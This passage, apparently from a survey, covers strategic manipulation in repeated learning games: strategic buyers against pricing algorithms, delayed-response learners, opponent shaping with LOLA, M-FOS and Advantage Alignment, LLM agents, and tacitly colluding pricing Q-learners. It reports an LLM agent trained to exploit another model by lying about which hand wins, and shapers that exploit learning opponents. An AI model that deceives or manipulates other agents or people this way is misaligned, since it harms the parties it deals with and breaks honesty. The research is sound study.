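If the learner really is impatient, the teacher loses 2,048 in payoff by punishing it for 128 rounds instead of making the fair demand at once. Exploiting a patient learner earns her only 1.5 more per round than fair cooperation, so she would need more than 1,365 rounds of exploitation to recover the loss. A reputation for never giving way would deter a patient learner from pretending to be impatient, but it would also prevent the teacher from retreating when the learner's impatience is real.

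*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) analyses a similar pretence about rewards instead of patience. An agent whose rewards are hidden can act throughout as if it had different rewards, and the other player can't prevent this. The pretence increases the agent's information rent, the extra income it gets because the other player can't see its rewards. To choose the most profitable false rewards, the agent has to know the other player's rewards and how she sets her policy.

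### Refusing a fair price

A buyer can also mislead a seller who is learning what to charge. Suppose an item is worth 1 to the buyer in every round. The seller asks for 0.8 and will lower the price to 0.4 for good if the buyer refuses. Refusing costs the buyer 0.2 now and gains him 0.4 in every later round, so he refuses if 0.4γ/(1 − γ) > 0.2, which means γ > 1/3. His refusal makes him look to the seller like someone who values the item at 0.5.

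In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied this problem in online advertising. Exchanges sell space on web pages through automated auctions, and some attract only one bidder. The seller's income then depends entirely on the minimum price she sets. The same advertiser may come back thousands of times a day.

An ordinary no-regret algorithm gives the seller little protection. If a buyer who values the space at 0.8 accepts only prices below 0.1, the algorithm learns to charge just under 0.1. Its regret is small because no other fixed price would have earned more from his answers, but the seller gets only an eighth of what an honest buyer would have paid. Amin and colleagues point out that a faster-learning algorithm lowers its price sooner.

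They therefore measure the seller's success by *strategic regret*, the difference between her income and what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepts every price below his value.

### Lowering the price slowly

Their simplest algorithm, Monotone, is for a buyer whose value v never changes. The price starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies it by a number β slightly below 1, and each acceptance leaves it unchanged. The buyer's best strategy is to refuse up to some point and accept from then on.

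At a price p, he can start accepting now, which is worth (v − p)/(1 − γ), or refuse once more and then accept βp, which is worth γ(v − βp)/(1 − γ). He prefers to start now if

p ≤ v(1 − γ)/(1 − γβ)

Amin and colleagues set β to √T/(1 + √T), where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. The table shows the result for a buyer with v = 0.8.

| Buyer's discount factor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
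|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals before he starts buying | 23 | 24 | 32 | 92 |
| Price he pays from then on | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The seller can choose β without knowing γ, but her income still depends on γ. Amin and colleagues prove that her average regret approaches zero as the game gets longer if the buyer's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is small compared with √T. Here √T is 100, and the buyer who gets the price down to half his value also has a horizon of 100, so he doesn't meet that condition.

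If she knew that γ was 0.99, she could lower the price by only 0.1% after each refusal. The buyer would then refuse 318 times and settle at about 0.73, earning her about 7,000 over the game instead of 4,000. With the smaller step, he gains so little from each refusal that he stops at a much higher price, though he takes longer to get there.

A second algorithm, Phased, handles buyers whose value varies at random from round to round. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In the first part of a phase, the seller tries every price on a list a set number of times. For the rest of the phase, she charges the price that earned the most in those trials. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part, because his answers there never affect a later price. Lying during the trials can still benefit him, but longer trials make him give up more good purchases before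 he gains anything. The trials must therefore be long enough both to discourage lying and to give accurate estimates.

### Why patience limits every seller

Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon. If he weighs all 10,000 rounds equally, his horizon is 10,000 and she loses at least 833. So when the buyer doesn't discount, no algorithm can guarantee that her loss grows more slowly than the length of the game. With γ = 0.99, the lower bound is only about 8 in total, so a good algorithm can still help her a lot.

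To prove this, they treat the entire game as a single sale. A buyer who knows the algorithm can work out what would happen if he behaved like a buyer with any other value, so he is in effect choosing from a menu where each item specifies how often he gets the goods and what he pays on average. No menu can extract nearly the full value from every possible buyer, because those with high values can always choose an item meant for those with low values.

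The seller could still get a good estimate of the buyer's values quickly by picking every price at random, since he would then have no reason to lie. But she can't use the estimate to set later prices, because a buyer who doesn't discount would change his answers if those prices depended on them.

According to *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), this research usually assumes an "almost myopic" buyer facing an infinitely patient seller. Amin and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that advertising loses value with delay. Advertisers want to reach people who have just looked at their products, and ad space long after a film's release is almost worthless to its promoter.

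*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) studies a seller who also discounts. She knows how buyers' values are distributed but not the value of the buyer she faces. If both players have the same discount factor, she can't do better than charging the best single price in every round, so learning from the buyer's answers doesn't increase her revenue. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that price is 0.5.

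The seller can earn more than she would from a constant price if her discount factor differs from the buyer's. Suppose the buyer has γ = 0.95 and the seller has γ = 0.8. A payment of 0.5 every round is worth 2.5 to her. She could instead offer him all future goods for a single payment of 10 in the first round. Any buyer who values each good at 0.5 or more would accept. Vanunts and Drutsa call this the "big deal" and show that it is optimal when the seller is less patient. When the buyer is less patient, she can still earn more by changing prices, but the best prices depend on both discount factors and usually have to be found numerically.

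### Reacting slowly

The small price steps and long trial periods reduce what the buyer can gain soon after a lie. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In each round of their model, a principal moves and an agent sees her move before responding. The principal, who is in the teacher's position, doesn't know the agent's payoffs, but he knows her payoffs and her learning algorithm. He discounts his future payoffs by γ, while she doesn't discount hers.

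If the agent were myopic, each response would honestly reveal which action he preferred. To bring a patient agent close to this, the principal waits before she uses what she has seen. Suppose his action in the current round can't affect her behaviour until D rounds later, and his payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1. By misleading her, he can raise his payoff by at most 1 in each round from then on. Discounted to the present, this is worth at most

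γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

He will therefore never choose an action that earns him less than his best current response by more than this amount. To keep the amount below a small ε, the principal can solve for D.

| Discount factor | Delay needed for ε = 0.1 | Delay needed for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 104 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 11,508 |

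Patience affects the delay far more than the required accuracy does. At γ = 0.9, making ε ten times smaller adds 22 rounds, while raising γ to 0.99 adds 644. These delays allow for the worst case, in which one lie raises the agent's payoff from 0 to 1 in every later round. The agent would gain less from most lies, so a shorter delay may often be enough.

The principal now faces an agent who is nearly myopic, so she needs a learning algorithm that tolerates his small errors. This is fairly simple in pricing. With ε = 0.1, a buyer may refuse a price of 0.5 if his value is 0.58, but not if it is 0.7. The seller should take a refusal at 0.5 to mean his value is below 0.6, and an acceptance to mean it is above 0.4. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an algorithm with the required delay built in has no more regret against the patient agent than it could have against an agent who makes errors of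 this size. The delay can still add to her regret.

Reacting slowly wouldn't help a teacher in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a learner cooperates only because its present move affects how she treats it soon afterwards. A long delay removes this incentive as well as the incentive to lie, and a nearly myopic learner defects. Slow reaction suits games in which the teacher can make a move, such as setting the right price, that makes the learner's best immediate response good for her.

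### The cost of waiting

The crudest way to create a delay is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in rotation, with each copy learning only from its own rounds. With 44 copies, the first acts in rounds 1, 45, 89 and so on, and each acts about 227 times over 10,000 rounds. With the 688 copies needed at γ = 0.99, each acts only 14 or 15 times. The principal's total regret can be as much as D times that of a single copy.

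Haghtalab and colleagues usually do better by having the principal run a test once, then use her best current strategy until it is safe to act on the agent's response. For a buyer with a fixed value, this is a cautious binary search. The seller starts out knowing only that the value is between 0 and 1, so she posts a price of 0.5 and allows for an error of a quarter of the range. If the buyer accepts, she concludes that his value is at least 0.25, and if he refuses, that it is at most 0.75. Either answer eliminates a quarter of the range, whereas an honest answer from a myopic buyer would have eliminated half.

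Between tests, the seller posts a price low enough that the buyer is sure to want the item. He has no reason to refuse it, since she ignores his answers in those rounds. As she narrows the range of his possible values, this safe price rises towards his true value and she loses less revenue by waiting. Her total regret is of order log T plus a term slightly larger than the buyer's horizon, so his patience adds to her regret instead of multiplying the log T term.

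Haghtalab and colleagues mainly apply their work to security games, in which a defender divides guards among n targets and an attacker chooses one of them. A patient attacker might attack a target he cares little about to draw guards away from the one he wants. The number of tests that earlier methods needed grew like n³, even with a myopic attacker who always gave his exact best response. Their method needs roughly n tests and also tolerates small errors. It raises the protection of whichever target the attacker chooses until he is almost indifferent between the targets worth attacking.

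The loss due to patience still multiplies the loss due to learning in strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a better result from a classifier, and in general games with finitely many actions.

### Choosing a delay without knowing γ

A principal who doesn't know γ can protect herself by choosing a delay long enough for the most patient agent she considers possible. If she allows for γ = 0.99 and the agent's γ is actually 0.9, she waits almost 16 times as long as necessary. If she makes the opposite mistake and uses a delay of 44 rounds for an agent with γ = 0.99, the formula only limits his gain from a lie to 64. That gives her no protection, because he can't give up more than 1 in a single round.

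For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues found a way to avoid choosing a single delay. The principal runs several copies of her algorithm, with delays of 2, 4, 8 and higher powers of 2. The copy with a delay of 2 uses every second round, the copy with a delay of 4 uses every fourth, and so on. Each copy keeps its own range of possible solutions.

The agent may mislead the fast copies, but the slow ones get reliable answers. The principal doesn't know which copies are slow enough, so she looks for a solution that lies in every copy's range. If there isn't one, she drops the fastest copy and tries again until the remaining ranges overlap. She never has to drop a sufficiently slow copy, because the ranges of all such copies contain the true solution. Some misled fast copies may remain, but they do little harm because they can only narrow the overlap within a reliable copy's range.

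If the agent's errors must stay below 0.1, the first reliable copy at γ = 0.9 has a delay of 64 and acts about 156 times in 10,000 rounds. At γ = 0.99, it has a delay of 1,024 and acts only 10 times. The principal still learns more slowly from a more patient agent, but she is no longer slowed by guarding against more patience than he has. However, her regret in security games rises by a factor of about log T. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether she could avoid this increase.

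### Agents who misreport their type

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) applies the same idea to a principal who knows even less. In every round, the agent has a randomly drawn private type that affects both players' rewards. The principal announces how she will act on each type he might report, and he then reports one, truthfully or not. She never sees his true type, his action or his reward. At the start, she also doesn't know her own reward function, the game's length or the agent's discount factor.

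A patient agent might misreport his type to mislead her about what he wants. Wu and colleagues have her wait before using his reports. In the meantime, she either repeats an earlier rule or acts at random. If rewards lie between −B and B and the delay is ℓ rounds, he would give up at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) in the current round by misreporting. This is the formula above, with the maximum gain per round changed from 1 to 2B.

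The principal infers the agent's preferences from the types he reports under different rules, narrowing them down by a form of binary search. She then chooses a rule that leaves a margin for errors in these estimates, so that telling the truth remains his best choice. In long games her regret grows roughly like √T, where T is the number of rounds, measured against the best she could do if the agent were myopic and she knew all the rewards.

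Much of the research still assumes a myopic agent. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025) studies a leader who learns what a follower wants by offering payments for particular actions. Each acceptance or refusal rules out some of the follower's possible preferences. This works because the follower takes any offer that makes him better off in that round. A patient follower could refuse good offers until the leader raised them.

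### When manipulation helps the principal

Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, found that a principal facing a myopic agent can overcome her lack of information by first exploring and then committing to an estimate. Her regret over T rounds then grows no faster than √T. If the agent is patient, her regret may grow in proportion to T, because he may gain by misleading her throughout.

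Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, examined cases between these extremes. The agent has a private type, a single number. The principal estimates it from noisy observations of his actions and sets his incentives based on her estimate. Neither player discounts. A budget limits the sum of the squared differences between the agent's actions and his best immediate responses over the whole game.

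The best regret she can guarantee is of the same order as this budget, but never below the order of log T, because the noise alone causes that much regret, and never above the order of T. Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9, so a budget of 5 makes little difference to the guarantee, while a budget of 100 raises it to the order of 100. She can achieve this order without knowing the budget by taking a simple average of past observations, adjusted for how a myopic agent would respond.

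The teacher can't do better because identifying a learner's type accurately would itself give the learner a reason to lie. If she could reliably tell two similar types apart, a learner of one type could gain by imitating the other.

A little manipulation can even help the principal. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the agent's type is either 1 or −1 and the principal estimates it with a crude rule that uses only the latest observation. If his type is 1 and he responds honestly, her estimate averages only 0.46. He wants her to believe his type is 3, so he exaggerates, which moves her estimate closer to the true value. With a manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round, her estimate rises to about 0.48 and her average loss per round falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01, his distorted actions hurt her more than the better estimate helps, and her loss rises to 0.155.

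The improvement is less than 0.3%, and for some other values of her costs, manipulation hurts her from the start. The improvement also depends on her poor choice of learning rule. If she averaged her observations properly and the agent responded honestly, her average loss per round would shrink towards zero.

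## Teachers that learn how to steer other learners

People designed the teaching methods described so far (tit-for-tat, extortion and a slow sequence of price cuts) in advance, each to suit a particular kind of learner. A teacher can also be a program that learns for itself how its moves change what the other player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns, and therefore how it later behaves.

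### Leading a slow learner on

In *Playing is believing* (2001), Chang and Kaelbling built a program to exploit learners called policy hill-climbers. A hill-climber keeps Q-values and a probability for each action. After every round, it shifts these probabilities by a small fixed amount towards the action with the highest Q-value. It treats its opponent's behaviour as fixed.

The exploiting program estimates the size of those shifts by counting how often the hill-climber used each action in the last 5,000 rounds and in the 5,000 before that, then dividing the difference by 5,000.

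Chang and Kaelbling tested the program in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. The hill-climber wins 1 from the exploiter if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the hill-climber always shows tails at first. The exploiter shows heads and wins every round, while the hill-climber slowly shifts towards heads. Once the hill-climber shows heads more than half the time, the exploiter starts to lose. The exploiter then moves towards tails only as fast as the hill-climber is moving towards heads, because an immediate switch would make the hill-climber turn back before it had become predictable. By the time the exploiter has reached an even mix, the hill-climber shows heads almost every time. The exploiter then switches entirely to tails, wins nearly every round, and repeats the cycle in the other direction.

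In theory, the exploiter gains an average of 1/2 a round in the winning phases and loses 1/6 a round in the losing phases. The phases are equally long, so it gains 1/6 a round overall, in a game where neither player should gain anything from a careful opponent. In the experiment, the exploiter had to rely on estimates and gained 0.08 a round, about half the theoretical amount.

The teacher didn't need to know the hill-climber's discount factor, because it makes no difference to a learner with only one state. The learning rate matters here, and an opponent can estimate it by watching the hill-climber.

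### Changing the learner's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a more general method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It is meant for opponents that are naive learners. A naive learner adjusts its policy in small steps, each in the direction that would most increase its own discounted return if the other player's policy stayed the same. A LOLA player chooses its own adjustment to do well after the naive learner's next step.

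Suppose the teacher's policy depends on one number, x, and the learner's on another, y. Their returns are V_T and V_L, and η is the learner's step size. A naive teacher would change x in proportion to ∂V_T/∂x, the effect of x on her own return. A LOLA teacher changes it in proportion to

∂V_T/∂x + η · (∂V_T/∂y) · (∂²V_L/∂x∂y)

In the added term, ∂V_T/∂y is how much the teacher gains if the learner increases y. The last factor is how much a change in x alters the learner's incentive to increase y. Their product, multiplied by η, is what the teacher gains by steering the learner's next step.

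Foerster and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

As a simple example in this game, let the learner cooperate with probability y in every round. The teacher cooperates with probability x if the learner cooperated in the previous round, and defects otherwise. We can call x her reciprocity. Her response reaches the learner one round late, so the learner's discounted average is

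V_L = −2 − y + 2γxy

and the teacher's undiscounted average is

V_T = −2 + 2y − xy

A naive teacher would lower x, because reciprocating lowers her payoff and she treats y as fixed. LOLA adds the term η × (2 − x) × 2γ. If x = 0.8, y = 0.5 and η = 1, the naive part is −0.5 and the added term is 2.4γ. With a patient learner at γ = 0.96, the total is +1.8, so she reciprocates more. At γ = 0.1, the total is about −0.26, so she reciprocates less. At γ = 0, the added term is zero because there is nothing to steer.

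She needs the learner's payoffs, step size and discount factor to calculate the term. Foerster and colleagues set both players' discount factor, γ, to 0.96 in this game, explaining that cooperation requires a long horizon.

With exact knowledge of the returns, a LOLA player averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, so LOLA's influence helped the naive learner too. Two LOLA players averaged −1.04 each and usually played tit-for-tat.

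LOLA was less reliable when it had to estimate the other player's policy from that player's moves. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that colour. Pairs of LOLA players took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's policies, and about 60% of the time when they didn't.

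### Practising on many learners

LOLA looks only one update ahead and needs a model of how the learner updates. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that avoids both limits. M-FOS picks a policy and plays a whole game with it against a learner. The learner then updates its own policy, and M-FOS picks its policy for the next game. After 100 games, M-FOS starts a new series with a new learner of the same kind. Over many series, a general-purpose training method adjusts M-FOS to increase its total reward across each series.

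In 1996, Brafman and Tennenholtz also treated the learner's internal state as the teacher's environment, but they computed the teacher's best policy from the learner's known update rule. M-FOS instead learns a policy from experience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it still receives the learner's current policy as input, but not the update rule.

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues.

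| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

With these payoffs, the third row implies that the naive learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS only about 40%. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner kept adjusting its policy, but too slowly to avoid being exploited.

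This goes beyond extortion, which can bring a teacher close to an average of −0.5 here but can't hold an optimally responding learner below the −2 it can get by always defecting. M-FOS pushed the naive learner below −2 by exploiting its small steps. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested M-FOS against a learner that saw each new policy in advance and calculated a near-optimal reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, still better than mutual cooperation, and its policy closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortion. If the learner cooperated throughout, it got about −1.58, so M-FOS's surplus over mutual defection was about three times the learner's.

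The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each opponent. With the other training method, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02.

To train two M-FOS players together, Lu and colleagues first had each play only naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with the other M-FOS player. The pair ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, where M-FOS sees past play but not the opponent's policy, it scored 44 against a standard learner's −25.

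### Helping a player that has been helpful

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplified shaping further. Its method assumes only that the other player tries to increase its return and favours actions with higher Q-values, and it doesn't simulate that player's updates.

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the player expected on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the player's own advantage in round t, Aₜ, with

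Aₜ + βγ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …) · Bₜ

where Bₜ is the other player's advantage in the same round and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if recent rounds have gone well for the player. In that case, the added term encourages actions that help the other player. If recent rounds have gone badly, it encourages actions that hurt the other player.

Suppose β = 1 and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the player and 3 for the other player. The player's own advantages were 1 in the last round and 2 in the round before. At γ = 0.9, the added term is 0.9 × (0.9 + 1.62) × 3, or about 6.8, so the total is 5.8 and generosity becomes more likely. If the earlier advantages had been −1 and −2, the total would be −7.8. At γ = 0.2, the added term has a magnitude of only about 0.17, too small to outweigh the player's immediate loss from being generous.

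In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, players trained this way behaved much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tried the method in a game where seven players pick apples from shared bushes, and the apples stop regrowing if the players strip the bushes bare. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and no other method scored above 0.94.

### Shaping between language models

Language models start out with many human habits, including a tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. They trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards in three games, and all the models became greedy.

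In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each, then simultaneously say how many coins they want. Each player averages 50 a round if both are honest and the one who values the coins more takes them all, but only 27.5 if both always demand everything.

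Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. When two of the resulting agents played Trust-and-Split together, they averaged 41.6 each. Against a greedy agent, they scored 26.2 to its 30.0, whereas agents trained to maximise the players' combined reward scored only 17.5 to its 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents weren't entirely fair to agents that always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to their 37.1. Two of the eight training runs in this game ended in greedy play.

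The researchers then trained new agents purely to exploit a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent's reward rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The agent sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the lie. Agents trained the same way against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because that was their best response. Advantage Alignment needs the other player's rewards only during training.

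In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried to produce exploitation instead. They adapted M-FOS's approach to Gemma-2-2b, an even smaller model. In their setup, ShapeLLM, two copies of the model play a series of five games of 20 rounds each. The learner updates after every game and sees only the last pair of moves. The shaper updates only after the whole series, and it also sees how often each outcome has occurred so far.

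Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as Maor and Solan's, from 0 for a lone cooperator to 4 for a lone defector. Two ordinary learners ended up in mutual defection, with 1 each. A shaper got 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, so the opponent almost always cooperated while the shaper almost always defected. An extortion strategy can earn at most 3.67 from an opponent that responds optimally. When an ordinary learner was given the outcome counts from the current game, both players still got 1.

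The shaper began by cooperating often, cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and then reduced it slowly. It cooperated more before exploiting an opponent that started out less cooperative. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, and the shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99. They trained a new shaper for each opponent, so these results don't show that one shaper could handle all three.

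The same method can benefit both players. When the researchers raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return. The opponent then earned an average reward of 2.86, nearly three times what it earned with another ordinary learner.

### Adapting within a single game

Language models can also adapt without further training by using what happened earlier in a conversation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in small sequence models, which learn to predict what comes next in a history of moves and rewards.

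Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced, so to do well it had to work out the opponent's strategy during the game and respond to it. Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if they trained only against each other or if the researchers told them who they were facing.

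Weis and colleagues explain this by the agents' vulnerability to extortion. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, so that it learned to adapt within a game, and then stopped its training. A new agent, trained against this one, learned to extort it. When two such extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through training. An agent that learns within a game can therefore also become a teacher over many games.

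### A discount factor the shaper has not met

The shapers in M-FOS and ShapeLLM don't need a value for the discount factor γ, but they learn to influence the particular learners they train with, so the unknown discount factor may still matter.

| Study | Learners' discount factor |
|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 0.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
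| Duque and colleagues | 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Piche and colleagues | 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.96 in Trust-and-Split |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1, in games of 20 rounds |

None of these studies varied the learner's discount factor between training and test, so they don't show what happens when a shaper meets a learner less patient than those it trained with.

The reciprocity example suggests that an exploitative shaper could fail badly. In that example, the learner gains by cooperating only if 2γx > 1, so the teacher's reciprocity x must be above 1/(2γ). If the learner always cooperates, the teacher's average payoff is −x, so she does best by reciprocating just enough to keep the learner cooperating.

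| Learner's discount factor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least reciprocity that makes cooperation worthwhile | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Teacher's average at that level | −1.00 | −0.83 | −0.63 | −0.56 | −0.52 |

A shaper that has trained only with learners at γ = 0.96 might settle on a reciprocity of 0.55. Any learner with γ below 0.91 would then learn to defect, and the shaper's average payoff would fall from −0.55 to −2. Full reciprocity earns less from patient learners but leads every learner with γ above 0.5 to cooperate. So shapers that end up near tit-for-tat, as LOLA and Advantage Alignment players do when they play others of the same type, are probably less sensitive to a wrong γ than shapers that learn to extort.

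We can learn little about patience from the largest gains in these studies. A learner that receives 0.10 a round for cooperating, when it could get at least 1 by defecting, is making a mistake at any discount factor. The shaper benefits because the learner is slow to correct this mistake, as in the block-pushing experiment of 1996. M-FOS's score against the learner that calculated near-optimal replies is more informative, but that learner's discount factor was also fixed.

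One remedy is to train a shaper with learners that have many different discount factors. M-FOS would then need a better memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The version that Lu and colleagues used takes in only the two players' latest policies, which is enough when all learners update in the same way. But a patient and an impatient learner can have identical policies at one moment and then react differently to the same treatment. To distinguish them, the shaper would need a record of how the learner had changed after earlier games. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* uses a network that carries such information from one game to the next, and ShapeLLM's outcome counts preserve some of it. The mixture of opponents in Weis and colleagues' study is a step toward such varied training, but those opponents play fixed strategies and don't learn or discount anything.

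### Choosing a learning algorithm as a strategy

If some programs learn to exploit others, people have to choose carefully which learning algorithms they deploy. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), call this choice a learning game. Each designer picks an algorithm, the algorithms play against each other, and each designer receives her algorithm's long-run average reward. A pair of algorithms is in *learning equilibrium* if neither designer could do better by switching algorithms. Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed this idea in 2003, seven years after their teaching experiments.

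LOLA looked like an equilibrium choice in 2017. Against a LOLA player, a designer got −1.04 by also using LOLA, −1.17 by using a more elaborate version that anticipates LOLA's own updates, and −1.54 by using a naive learner. In 2022, M-FOS got −0.73 against LOLA, so a designer with access to M-FOS would have switched to it. An equilibrium among existing algorithms can disappear when someone invents a new one.

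Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) to make exploitation unprofitable for the other designer. L-TFT tries to maximise the two players' combined reward and punishes the other program if it appears to be learning something else. Ordinary tit-for-tat responds to single moves, but a cooperative program that is still learning will sometimes make selfish moves by accident. L-TFT therefore bases its punishment on how the other program appears to be learning.

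L-TFT compares two explanations of the other program's recent behaviour. The first is that the program is a Q-learner that maximises the combined reward and explores at some unknown rate, while the second is that it could be following any policy. If the first, cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, L-TFT tries to minimise the other program's reward in the next 20-round game.

A cut-off between 0 and 1 sets how much worse the fit must be before L-TFT punishes. With a cut-off of 0.95, L-TFT punishes only on strong evidence. With 0.55, it punishes on weak evidence and sometimes punishes a cooperative partner. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs L-TFT's test on its own behaviour and acts selfishly whenever it expects to pass. The exploiter has to guess the cut-off to run this test.

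These are some of the average rewards over 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in LOLA's tests. The defender's reward comes first.

| Defender's cut-off | Against L-TFT with cut-off 0.55 | Against an exploiter that assumes 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.95 | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |

If the defender always used a cut-off of 0.95, the exploiter would guess correctly and earn more than an honest partner, but if the defender used 0.55, the exploiter would misjudge the test and be punished heavily. In equilibrium, the defender uses 0.95 with probability 88% and 0.55 with probability 12%, and the other designer chooses the exploiter only 12% of the time. Keeping the cut-off unpredictable deters most exploitation, although the defender still averages −1.23 and the other designer −1.08. In longer runs, the exploiters came to cooperate,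 and both players' rewards approached −1.

L-TFT is a poor teacher for a learner that pursues only its own reward. In the experiments, it punished such a learner and both did badly, whereas LOLA improved a naive learner's results. The punishment is aimed at the learner's designer, who can foresee that a selfish program would earn little and choose another.

The designer's patience therefore matters as well as the program's. Clifton and Riché count only long-run averages, as if designers didn't discount. A designer who cares mainly about the first 4,000 rounds might still deploy an exploiter, even one with a high γ in its code. L-TFT also requires knowledge of the other program's rewards, and Clifton and Riché point out that a designer could gain by misrepresenting them.

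## Pricing algorithms that rivals can steer

A firm that buys pricing software chooses a learning algorithm as its strategy, much like the designers in Clifton and Riché's learning games. Such software is common. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, so most evidence on pricing algorithms that learn comes from simulations.

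### How learning sellers arrive at high prices

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products and setting prices simultaneously in every round. Each firm used a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95 and a choice of 15 prices. The learner's state recorded both firms' last prices, which gives 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that cared only about immediate profit would have charged about 1.47, while a monopolist's markup over cost would have been about twice as large.

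The researchers measured the *profit gain*, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, although the programs could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and lowered it in more than 95% of cases. The programs never learned grim trigger. Two exploring learners that used it would soon have trapped each other in a price war.

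Such punishments deter only a seller that values later rounds. In this market, grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices if γ is at least about 0.4. In the simulations, the profit gain fell from over 80% at high discount factors to 16% at γ = 0.35. The 16% overstates the cooperation, because rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would alone produce a gain of about 12%.

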